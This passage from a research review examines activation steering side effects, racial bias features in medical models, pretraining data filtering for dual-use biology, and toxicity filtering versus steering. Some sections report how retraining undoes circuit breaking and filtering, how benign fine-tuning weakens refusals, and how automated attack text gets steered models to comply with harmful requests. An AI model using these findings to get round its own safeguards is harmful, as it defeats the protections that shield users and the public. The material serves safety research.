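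To see whether these associations affected the models' answers, they turned the feature up while the models judged whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Turning up a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points. None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason. The method left out the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and doing so can change answers by itself, but this probably doesn't explain the difference because the second feature had little effect.

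Turning the feature up makes the model more biased, and in a simple task, turning it off made the model fairer. The researchers had the model invent 500 case histories of patients with each condition they tested. The table shows the share of these patients who were Black.

| Condition | No change | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
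| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

They then gave the models real hospital notes and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. In another task, they asked whether a patient in a written scenario should get pain medication. Each case came in two versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. For each version, they subtracted the logit for "no" from the logit for "yes", and they measured bias as the difference between the two results.

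For fibroids, the average difference was 0.51. If the model gave "yes" and "no" equal chances for a white patient, this would raise the chance of "yes" to 62 per cent for an otherwise identical Black patient. Removing all nine race features found in this model reduced the difference by only 0.05, which would lower that chance to 61 per cent. It reduced the bias for high blood pressure by 0.03 and had no effect in the other three of the five tests. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced bias in four of the five, but overcorrected for cocaine.

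Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be fairly localised in the model's activations during simple tasks, but spread among medical concepts in realistic ones. If so, removing more of the information about race could also remove information the model needs for a diagnosis. They call this kind of steering only marginally effective for realistic tasks. The study covers two small models and notes from one hospital, so it doesn't rule out better results elsewhere.

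### Can developers reduce the side effects?

The refusal feature did much of its damage on prompts that didn't need it. Conditional steering addresses this by adding the direction only when the prompt seems to call for it:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v* if cos(*h*ₚ, *c*) > θ, and *h*′ = *h* otherwise

Here *h*ₚ is an activation vector from the prompt, *c* is a direction for the kind of prompt that needs steering, such as a harmful request, and θ is a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar method in which a separate classifier decides whether to steer.

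The paper's figures give an idea of the possible benefit. Suppose such a check detected 90 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless ones, and that its mistakes were unrelated to which requests the model tends to refuse. With the feature at 10, the model would refuse about 87 per cent of harmful requests instead of 91, but only about 8 per cent of harmless ones instead of 41. Its benchmark scores would stay the same as long as the questions didn't trigger the steering.

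Siu and colleagues tested conditional steering. When they dropped their limit on changes to ordinary answers, steering became more effective for refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. Adding the condition kept the gain for refusal and brought entanglement back to about its level with the limit. For hallucination, conditional steering was usually the most effective setting and added only a little entanglement.

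Conditional steering did poorly for bias because the questions in the bias tests looked too much like ordinary prompts, so the condition often triggered steering when it shouldn't have. Flattery may have the same problem, since a model can flatter a user in reply to almost any request. Conditional steering also doesn't reduce side effects in the answers it does steer.

A weaker push is simpler, and works best against damage that rises steeply with strength. In Phi-3 Mini, lowering the clamp from 12 to 10 reduced the share of harmful requests refused by 5 percentage points but recovered 23 points on MMLU. A weaker push works less well against overlap. In the humour example, halving the strength from 5 to 2.5 halves the shift towards informality from 1.5 to 0.75, but also halves the shift towards humour.

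Yang, Jiang and colleagues likewise found that side effects generally grew with the intended effect in both models they tested. Some weak interventions improved scores on other tests. Steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed those gains, which suggests they came from a link between the concepts rather than from the small disturbance itself. But weak steering isn't guaranteed to be safe, because Anthropic's gender and age results came from strengths that left general ability intact.

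Steering at a later layer should leave fewer layers that can turn the push into something else. The evidence for this is indirect, and steering at late layers had little effect of any kind in Ronge and colleagues' tests. The broad tests of side effects weren't designed to compare layers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues used layer 20 for every method that steers a single layer, and Siu and colleagues chose layers mainly by how well they produced the intended behaviour.

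Developers can also try to predict side effects before they steer. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* does this with two pieces learned from fewer than 2,100 ordinary answers per model. One is a matrix *W* that estimates how a change at the steered layer will look four or five layers later. The other is a direction *r* for recognising each behaviour at that later layer. The predicted effect on the behaviour is

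(*Wv*)·*r*

Unlike cosine similarity, this method can give different predictions for the effect of humour on accuracy and the effect of accuracy on humour. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting the size of effects, which depended mostly on how easily each behaviour changes under any steering. A developer could use it to decide which behaviours to test first, but would still need to run the tests because roughly a quarter of the predicted directions were wrong.

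## How does data filtering change a model, and how well does it work?

How well data filtering works depends largely on how accurately the developer can pick out the text that the model shouldn't learn from.

### From a target to a trained model

Data filtering starts with deciding what to remove, and the boundary is often hard to define. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) wanted a model that knew biology but not medicine, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They counted virology and human physiology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy, though other researchers could reasonably have chosen differently.

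People, or a capable language model, then label a sample of documents as unwanted or acceptable, and the developer trains a classifier on that sample. The classifier must use little compute per document because it has to score the whole training set. The developer removes the documents that score above a threshold, trains a model on the rest, and compares it with a model trained on the same amount of unfiltered text.

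Filtering is difficult in large part because unwanted documents are rare. Suppose a training set has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are unwanted, and a filter catches 95 per cent of the unwanted documents but wrongly flags 4 per cent of the others.

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted documents | 9,500 | 500 |
| Other documents | 39,600 | 950,400 |

The filter removes 49,100 documents, of which only about 19 per cent were unwanted. Acceptable documents outnumber unwanted ones 99 to 1, so they make up most of the removals even though the filter's error rate on them is small. Filtering still cuts the unwanted share of the training set from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, but 500 unwanted documents remain. A lower threshold would remove some of these, along with more acceptable documents.

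Researchers often sum up a classifier's quality in an F1 score, which combines recall (the share of unwanted documents it catches) with precision (the share of flagged documents that really are unwanted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, recall is 0.95 and precision is 0.19, so F1 is 0.32. If the developer had tested the same filter on a sample where half the documents were unwanted, its precision would have been 0.96 and its F1 0.95. A high score on a balanced sample is therefore poor evidence of how much acceptable text a filter will remove from a real training set.

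A classifier can also score well on test documents and still filter real training data badly. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best was a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an F1 of 0.96 on test documents written by language models. Running it on the whole training set would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94. When they added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step, the filter stopped working, and the model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on weapons-related questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones, and that a prompt is a clumsy way to specify what is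 harmful.

### Why removed text has no effect, and why a capability can form anyway

The adjustment to the weights after each batch depends on gradients. The gradient for a token describes how much the loss at that token would change if each weight changed slightly, and training moves the weights θ against the sum of these gradients:

θ ← θ − η Σₜ ∇ℓₜ

Here ℓₜ is the loss at token *t*, ∇ℓₜ is its gradient and η sets the step size. Suppose three tokens have gradients of 2, −1 and 4 for one weight, and η is 0.1. The gradients sum to 5, so the weight falls by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If a filter removes the third token, the sum is 1 and the weight falls by only 0.1. A removed document has no tokens in any batch, so it adds nothing to any of these sums.

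However, documents that the filter keeps can change the weights in the same way. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, a few of which contained a line or two of French, such as a quoted saying. Rathi and Radford recall that this was enough for the model to show some basic French when a prompt required it. A filter that removed documents in French would have left those lines in place.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much such leftovers matter by training a small model on English and Spanish children's stories while trying to keep it from learning Spanish. When the filter let through even a few of the Spanish stories, the model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly. The researchers expect larger models to learn more from each example, so the 500 documents that got past the filter in the worked example could matter more for a larger model.

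An alternative to filtering is to keep the unwanted text but control where the model stores what it learns from it. Researchers set aside a small part of the network, let the flagged text update only those weights, and set them to zero after training. When the target was Spanish stories, those that nobody had flagged also updated mainly the reserved weights, so labelling mistakes did less harm. In a test on English Wikipedia with biology as the target, the method removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss on other topics, but it slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6 per cent.

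A model may also learn a capability from correctly labelled documents. Classifiers flag text that is about the target, but Rathi and Radford point out that other text may improve a capability without mentioning it. General chemistry, for instance, could help a model answer questions about drugs. A developer who removed everything that might help would have little left to train on.

### Removing biology from a seven-billion-weight model

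The fullest public test of this approach is *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025 by researchers at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They tested whether a model could be ignorant of biology relevant to weapons without losing anything else. To measure this, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology that don't ask for dangerous instructions. The benchmark comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects.

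The filter had two stages. The first used a text search to check each document for technical terms. A language model had listed these terms from the papers, and a second pass through the same model had narrowed the list to 6,178. Documents with fewer than two of the terms went straight into the training set, and about 92 per cent of the pretraining documents passed this way.

In the second stage, a classifier trained on about 198,000 examples read the remaining documents. Most of the researchers' labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge might appear on the web in a lecture or an exam. So they had a model rewrite papers in those forms to train the classifier to recognise the content rather than the style.

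The list of terms caught 98 per cent of the unwanted documents in a labelled test set that included web pages, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were unwanted. That proportion was probably lower in the real training data, because more than a third of the test documents were unwanted. The list flagged 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents, while a version that also required the classifier to be at least 50 per cent sure removed only 0.94 per cent. The classifier therefore rated about eight in nine of the flagged documents as more likely harmless than not. This may be partly because the list included terms such as "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics".

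The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their strong filter used the list alone and removed all 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents that the list flagged, or about 35 million. It also removed 9.36 per cent of the documents for a final round of training on 50 billion tokens, which contained more science. Their weak filter was the same for pretraining, but in the final round it also used the classifier, set to flag anything with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being unwanted. This removed 4.96 per cent of the documents. The researchers replaced these with documents that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the model would still get plenty of science.

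They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. To reach that total, the filtered models had to repeat a little of their text. Building and running the filters used between 0.61 and 0.83 per cent as much computation as a single training run, which took about five days on 128 processors.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25 in the first three rows.

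| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, with all four answers in the prompt | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, with each answer scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| Choosing how an everyday scene continues | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

When the model couldn't compare the answers, both filters reduced its score to about the level of guessing. When it could compare them, it kept about half of its lead over guessing. Part of that lead may come from clues in the answers rather than knowledge, since always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original WMDP-Bio questions. The researchers had already removed 405 questions that three other models answered correctly without seeing the question, but subtler clues may remain.

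Filtering did little harm to the model's general ability. The weak filter left the MMLU score almost unchanged and the strong one lowered it by less than two points, although each had removed millions of harmless documents. No other test in the table showed a meaningful loss. However, even the unfiltered model was not very capable, and it scored far lower on MMLU than Olmo 3's assistant, which is about the same size. If neither the filtered models nor the unfiltered one had learned advanced biology, these tests could not show whether filtering makes it harder to learn.

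Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect. Their filtered model scored 30.8 per cent on weapons-related questions, compared with 33.7 for an unfiltered one. Random guessing would score 25, so filtering cut the model's lead over guessing by a third. They chose a filtering threshold that did not significantly lower scores on any of their tests of harmless ability, including chemistry and biology. A stricter threshold would have removed more weapons-related knowledge, but also more harmless knowledge.

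*Deep Ignorance* also tested whether adding false information about the target to the final round of training would make a model even less useful than leaving it ignorant. This didn't help, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps by making the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

### When the information is in the prompt

Filtering limits what a model can recall, but the model can still use information given in its prompt. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A filtered model connected to a search engine could look up missing information and use it in the same way.

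A method called circuit breaking did better on this test. It trains a finished model so that text on an unwanted subject no longer produces the usual activations, which makes it hard for the model to use such text even when it is in the prompt. Filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking resisted answering the questions when given the abstract. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the information.

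This weakness can be useful to a company that runs the model on its own servers. The company could give approved biologists access to a database of the removed material while everyone else used the same model without the database. A company that publishes the weights can't control access this way.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or remove a whole document, but a document about gardening may contain one paragraph on treating a snake bite. Rathi and Radford found that about 77 per cent of the documents in their training data, which came from educational web pages, contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were about medicine.

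To filter individual tokens, the researchers needed labels for single words in context. Labelling by hand would be slow, so they used a sparse autoencoder. From a public dictionary of about 16,000 features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, they had one language model describe each feature and another pick out the medical ones, then dropped those with unreliable descriptions. About 600 features remained. Since the features were only used to recognise text, their effects on the model's output didn't matter.

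A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were active on it at four or more standard deviations above their average. The researchers then added any neighbouring token on which at least one of the features was active at all, and repeated this step until no new tokens qualified. In the phrase "insert the catheter", "catheter" might meet the first threshold, and the weaker rule might then add "the", followed by "insert".

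Running a nine-billion-weight model over the whole training set would have taken far too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used the autoencoder to label a sample of about eight million tokens, then trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier combined two language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, because the words after "virus" may be needed to tell whether the subject is disease or computers. With 224 million weights, it reached an F1 of 0.89 on web text, better than a general-purpose model nearly twice its size.

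They compared two ways of treating the flagged tokens. Masking leaves them in the text but ignores the loss at those positions. If "catheter" is flagged in "The nurse inserted the catheter and went to lunch," the model doesn't train to predict "catheter", but it does train to predict "and went to lunch" from context that includes "catheter", so it can still learn something about how people use the word. Removal replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model learns nothing from the word itself but has to train on text with gaps.

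To measure the effect of filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They measured each filtered model's loss on medical text and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. For the largest model, the unfiltered version would need about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's computation with token removal, and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models, which is encouraging for their use in commercial systems.

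The figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the curve for unfiltered models well below the smallest one trained, which makes it less certain. The researchers describe their models as spanning two orders of magnitude in computation, too narrow a range to show a ratio this large directly. The figure is also based on loss, which masking and removal directly affect. The tests of medical knowledge are easier to interpret. On questions from an Indian and an American medical exam, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Their scores in science and other subjects stayed the same, apart from a slight fall in biology for the models with token filtering.

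Written answers got worse too. One model wrote that botulism, a form of food poisoning, is caused by bullying, peer pressure and social media. A judging model rated the answers from token-filtered models as far less correct than those from an unfiltered model. The drop is tenfold in the paper's text but up to twentyfold in the graph's caption. Answers to ordinary, non-medical requests were about as good as before.

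### Can an ignorant model learn to refuse?

One objection to filtering is that a model may need training data on a subject to handle it safely. A model trained without any text about a poison might not recognise a question about it as one to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else.

After token removal, the model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. Masking led to slightly fewer refusals than no filtering. The model trained on filtered documents learned the rule badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Only token removal therefore showed a benefit, and the experiment used models of a single size.

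The researchers think the model learns to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't, which is an easy distinction. Another of their tests supports this. Small models trained on token-filtered data could tell medical text from other text, but were much worse than an unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse only some.

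Token filtering also needs accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped a small share of the classifier's decisions, the filter became much less effective. A lower threshold can make up for a poor classifier because it filters more of the target text, but it also filters more of everything else. The model then does somewhat worse on all subjects, though a larger model trained on more text can recover much of that loss. Labels for whole sentences or documents, which are easier to collect, produced token classifiers that were only a little worse.

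### How long does the ignorance last?

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model without a steering vector or train it further. Filtering is attractive for models whose weights are published because it leaves less unwanted knowledge for further training to bring back. Filtering is usually compared with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model and often only hides it.

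The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens related to the target. *Deep Ignorance* reports that this is more than ten times what the best earlier methods could withstand. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles left the filtered models' scores on the target unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking. This matters because ordinary users often train a public model on their own documents and could remove a safeguard without meaning to.

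300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of what the models had already trained on, and the researchers don't claim it is a lot. Someone able to retrain a model could probably continue for longer. The researchers think finding enough good text on the subject would be a bigger obstacle than computing power.

Other studies found that filtering's advantage over unlearning varied widely. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, filtered models needed between 85 and 92 million tokens of retraining to recover knowledge of biology, compared with 13 million for models treated with an unlearning method called RMU. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, token removal required 13 times as much retraining as RMU, but document filtering required only 1.5 times as much. Because the subjects, models and filters all differed, these figures can't show how durable document filtering is in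 general, but they suggest that its durability depends heavily on how much of the target material gets through the filter.

Filtering may be less effective in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining to recover, relative to the computation used for their original training, although this proportion fell faster for RMU. They also suggest that much more capable models might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, has since warned companies against treating filtering as a robust solution for published models. He expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve, because they will be able to reason about whatever a user gives them.

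### Filtering only the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are small enough that a developer can filter them with a much better classifier. But by that stage the model has already learned from the unfiltered web, and leaving a subject out of the fine-tuning data doesn't erase what the model learned about it.

Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering works much better when it starts early, although they varied the starting point only within pretraining. Filtering from 40 per cent of the way through was about ten times less effective than filtering from the beginning, and starting near the end was far worse.

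It still makes sense to filter the later data to avoid teaching the subject again. In a small example from *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers trained two finished models, one filtered and one unfiltered, further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice exercises, after removing any that contained terms from their list. Both gained about two points on WMDP-Bio. The gap between them stayed the same, which indicates that the filtered model's low score came from missing knowledge rather than unfamiliarity with the format.

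### What developers disclose

Several leading developers have said that they filter pretraining data for safety. When OpenAI released models with public weights in August 2025, it said it had filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge (Fortune, 2025). *Deep Ignorance* lists similar statements from Google, Meta and Anthropic. None of these companies had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, one of the paper's authors, told Fortune that companies keep this information private for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks.

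Chen and colleagues give the most detailed account of data filtering from a large developer, with scores for the classifiers and for the finished model. They describe the model's size only as medium, and they don't say whether any released version of Claude used the filter.

Developers still varied in 2026 in how much they disclosed about filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data from the pretraining text, but it gives no amounts and leaves filters for specific harms to future models. The filtering it describes is closer to ordinary data cleaning than to removing a whole subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, and more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It adds that developers find filtering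 hard to apply to very large training sets because of cost, errors and damage to data quality.

Data filtering is also expensive for a developer who wants to offer different users different amounts of knowledge, since each version would need its own training run. Anthropic has described an experimental method called GRAM that is meant to avoid this. It resembles the approach of Shilov and colleagues, but puts each category of dual-use knowledge in its own removable compartment, so one training run could produce many versions. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not used GRAM in any of its production models, and isn't sure it ever will.

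## For a tendency such as toxicity, is it better to filter or to steer?

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed knowledge that a model can get only from a fairly small number of documents. Toxicity, by contrast, is a tendency, and a model needs no special knowledge to insult someone. Filtering out toxic text makes a model's output less toxic, but it can also make the model worse at recognising toxicity. In small models, adding toxic text to the training data and then steering against toxicity has worked better than training on clean text alone, although the size of the advantage depends heavily on the test.

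Most of these experiments measure toxicity with Perspective API, which automatically scores how likely a text is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion.

### The first comparisons

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, had GPT-2 continue each one 25 times, and counted how many openings had at least one toxic continuation.

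They tried several remedies, including training GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents and applying PPLM, a forerunner of today's steering methods. PPLM alters the model's activations as it writes, using a toxicity classifier to compute each change. The table gives the percentage of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation.

| Method | Toxic openings | Harmless openings |
|---|---|---|
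| No change | 88 | 48 |
| Banning a list of offensive words | 81 | 43 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 59 | 23 |
| PPLM | 49 | 17 |

PPLM has the lowest figures, but the researchers drew only 10 continuations per opening for it, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one. With 10 draws instead of 25, the further-trained model would have scored between 30 and 59 per cent on toxic openings, so we can't tell from the table which method was better. PPLM was also slow, taking about 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2. Later steering methods avoid most of this delay by adding a direction computed in advance.

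GPT-2 had already learned from toxic web pages before the further training, so that training wasn't filtering in the full sense. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) filtered before pretraining. They took C4, a cleaned set of web pages, dropped every document whose Perspective score exceeded a threshold, and trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the rest. They measured how toxic each model's output was, then fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text and tested it on four sets of examples.

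| Filter | Data kept | Toxic output, toxic openings | Toxic output, harmless openings | Recognition, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.6 | 41.8 | 88.9 |
| Moderate | 75.8% | 65.2 | 30.0 | 87.3 |
| Strictest | 60.8% | 55.0 | 19.8 | 84.3 |
| Least toxic text removed | 92.2% | 87.8 | 49.6 | 90.1 |

The moderate filter seems a good trade-off, since it lowered toxic output by 19 points on toxic openings and recognition by less than two. The strictest filter reduced recognition more, mostly on the two sets of examples that people had written to fool a classifier, where scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. Fine-tuning on labelled examples didn't make up for what the model had missed in pretraining. Removing the least toxic text, by contrast, raised recognition to its highest level.

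The strictest filter also lowered question-answering scores by 2.7 per cent on average, even on subjects unrelated to toxicity. Longpre and colleagues note that the cause may simply be the smaller amount of training text.

*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) found a similar trade-off. Cleaning toxicity out of the raw text before training greatly reduced toxic output but slightly lowered the quality of the writing. Stronger cleaning can also make the output more conservative and weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity.

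A company that moderates comments needs a model that recognises toxicity. Recognition may also matter for steering, because a developer can subtract a direction for toxicity only if the model has a reasonably distinct one.

### Does toxic training data make steering easier?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, proposed that a model trained on more toxic text would be easier to steer away from toxicity. They reasoned that a model trained on very little toxic text may represent toxicity along a direction that it also uses for common, harmless concepts. Subtracting that direction to reduce toxicity would then also damage the model's ordinary text.

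They measured a feature's overlap as its largest cosine similarity, ignoring the sign, with any other feature:

overlap(*i*) = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ|

where every *v* has length 1. Suppose three directions lie in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Each has an overlap of 0.5. If they lie at 0, 80 and 100 degrees instead, the one at 0 has an overlap of only 0.17, but the other two have an overlap of 0.94. A model can therefore give one feature a cleaner direction at the expense of others. Li and colleagues call this measure entanglement, but it is different from the score of that name in *SteeringSafety*, which measured changes in behaviour.

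They tested the idea in a toy model whose residual stream had only four numbers. Its training text consisted of 12 repeating sequences of symbols, which came from three sets of rules with four sequences each. Twelve directions can't avoid each other in four dimensions, and the largest overlap is always at least

√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) = 0.43

The researchers varied how much of the text came from one set of rules and trained ten toy models on each mix. When sequences from that set were rare, their direction overlapped more with the others. The overlap fell sharply as the researchers added examples, towards about 0.8, the level of the common sequences. This suggests that scarcity makes a direction less distinct, but it doesn't show that extra data can make a direction more distinct than the rest.

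For a more realistic test, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights. Each version got the same 20 billion tokens from C4, which served as clean text. They added text from 4chan, an online forum known for unrestricted, often abusive discussion, in steps of 5 per cent from zero to 25 per cent. They trained each version twice.

Adding toxic text did little harm to general ability. With the same total amount of training text, MMLU scores ranged from 31.2 per cent with no toxic data to 32.8 per cent with 20 per cent toxic data, although random guessing would score 25 per cent.

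They then trained a linear classifier on the activations of each of the model's 384 attention heads (16 per layer) to tell toxic text from harmless text. With 25 per cent 4chan text, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and more heads reached high accuracy. This is evidence that the model represented toxicity more clearly, but classifier accuracy doesn't directly measure how much the toxicity direction overlaps with others.

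The researchers steered the models with inference-time intervention, which shifts the activations of selected attention heads while the model generates text. They steered the top 30 heads at strengths of 4, 8 and 12. The models then continued 3,000 prompts from Toxigen, a set of toxic and harmless texts about 13 demographic groups, and 3,000 from Gehman and colleagues' set. Perspective API scored the continuations from 0 to 100, where higher means more toxic. The researchers measured loss on ordinary web text.

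| Training data | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

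Without steering, training on toxic data made the model more toxic on both tests. When both models were steered, the one trained on 10 per cent toxic text was less toxic than the clean one at every steering strength. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10 per cent made the steered models more toxic, but they remained less toxic than the steered clean model.

Comparing the two models at the same strength is misleading, however, because the same strength did more damage to the model with toxic data. A rise in loss from 2.60 to 2.88 means the probability of the correct next token is typically about 24 per cent lower, and a rise from 2.60 to 3.23 means it is about 47 per cent lower. A fairer comparison uses settings that raised the loss by similar amounts.

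The model trained with toxic data scored 8.19 on Toxigen at a loss of about 2.85, while the clean model scored 19.82 at a slightly higher loss of 2.88. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the clean model was slightly better at these losses, scoring 13.33 compared with 14.28. Linear interpolation between the clean model's medium and strong results gives a score of about 14.7 at a loss of 2.85, so the two models are practically equal on that test.

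Including toxic data in training gives a better result when steering is light. At a loss of 2.65, the same kind of estimate puts the clean model at about 34 on Toxigen and 24 on Real Toxicity Prompts, while the model trained with toxic data scored 16 and 20. The advantage of including toxic data is therefore large on Toxigen at every level of damage, but on Real Toxicity Prompts it is small with light steering and disappears with heavier steering.

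The difference may be because the researchers trained the classifiers for the attention heads on Toxigen texts. If they also used those classifiers to determine the heads and directions for steering, the method would suit Toxigen better than prompts from elsewhere.

The fine-tuning results support the main idea more strongly. After preference training with DPO, the clean model scored 29.67 on Real Toxicity Prompts and the model with 10 per cent toxic data scored 13.02, with almost equal losses of 2.71 and 2.73. On Toxigen, the clean model scored 38.86 and the model with toxic data scored 27.45. With supervised fine-tuning, toxic data improved the score on each test by only about two points. Toxic data therefore helps with fine-tuning as well as steering, and on Real Toxicity Prompts the benefit was greater with preference training.

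A test against deliberate attacks is less convincing. The researchers searched automatically for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack worked on 46 per cent of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5 per cent for the model trained on toxic data. This difference could be due to chance, and strong steering had damaged the model trained on toxic data considerably more than the clean one.

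### What the 4chan experiment leaves open

Li and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't assume that removing bad data leads to better models. Their results support that caution, but they don't establish 10 per cent as the right proportion of bad data for every model. The researchers say that developers have to find the right proportion by experiment.

These models were small and trained on little text. Olmo 3 7B trained on more than 200 times as many tokens. Trillions of training tokens may include enough toxic text for a model to form a distinct direction for toxicity, even if the toxic share is far below 10 per cent. If so, adding more toxic text would bring no benefit.

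The experiment also added text from a single forum, 4chan, whereas a filter removes scattered documents from ordinary web pages. 4chan has its own slang and subjects, so part of what the model learned may be how to recognise that forum. The clean data still contained some toxic text, since Longpre and colleagues made their models less toxic by further filtering a similar version of C4.

Automatic scoring adds more uncertainty. Gehman and colleagues rated 100 GPT-2 texts for toxicity, and their ratings correlated with Perspective's automatic scores at 0.65. Perspective overestimates toxicity in text that mentions a minority, such as "I'm a gay man". A steered model might therefore lower its toxicity score on Toxigen partly by mentioning minorities less often, without becoming less hostile towards them.

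The choice also depends on whether the developer publishes the weights. If they do, anyone can run the model without steering, which raises its score on Real Toxicity Prompts from 31 to 46. For a published model, clean data is the safer choice unless fine-tuning has already reduced the toxicity, and further training may undo that reduction.

### Are tendencies harder to filter than knowledge?

In a separate experiment, *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that filtering can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of them. They then fine-tuned every model in the same way, including on examples of refusing harmful requests.

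The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics. Harmless training of this kind can weaken a model's refusals, so it tests how well those refusals last. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards. From the third row on, each row adds another kind of text to the selection in the row above.

| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
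| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten versions of documents scored 1 to 3 added | 33.6% |
| Refusals based on documents scored 4 or 5 added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |

The rewritten documents kept the facts but added context that explained the harm. In one, a web page for a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racist violence. Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on safe documents did worse because it hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe text.

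The five-point rise is a weaker result than the fall that followed. It comes from one pair of small models, and keeping only the safest documents may have removed useful text along with harmful text. The later rows show that adding examples of good responses helps, but that doesn't by itself show that filtering hurts.

These results seem to conflict with the success of filtering against dual-use biology. *Deep Ignorance* examined the conflict by testing some of Maini's models. The filtered ones didn't consistently resist harmful retraining better than the unfiltered ones. They also produced the unwanted behaviour when the prompt contained examples of it.

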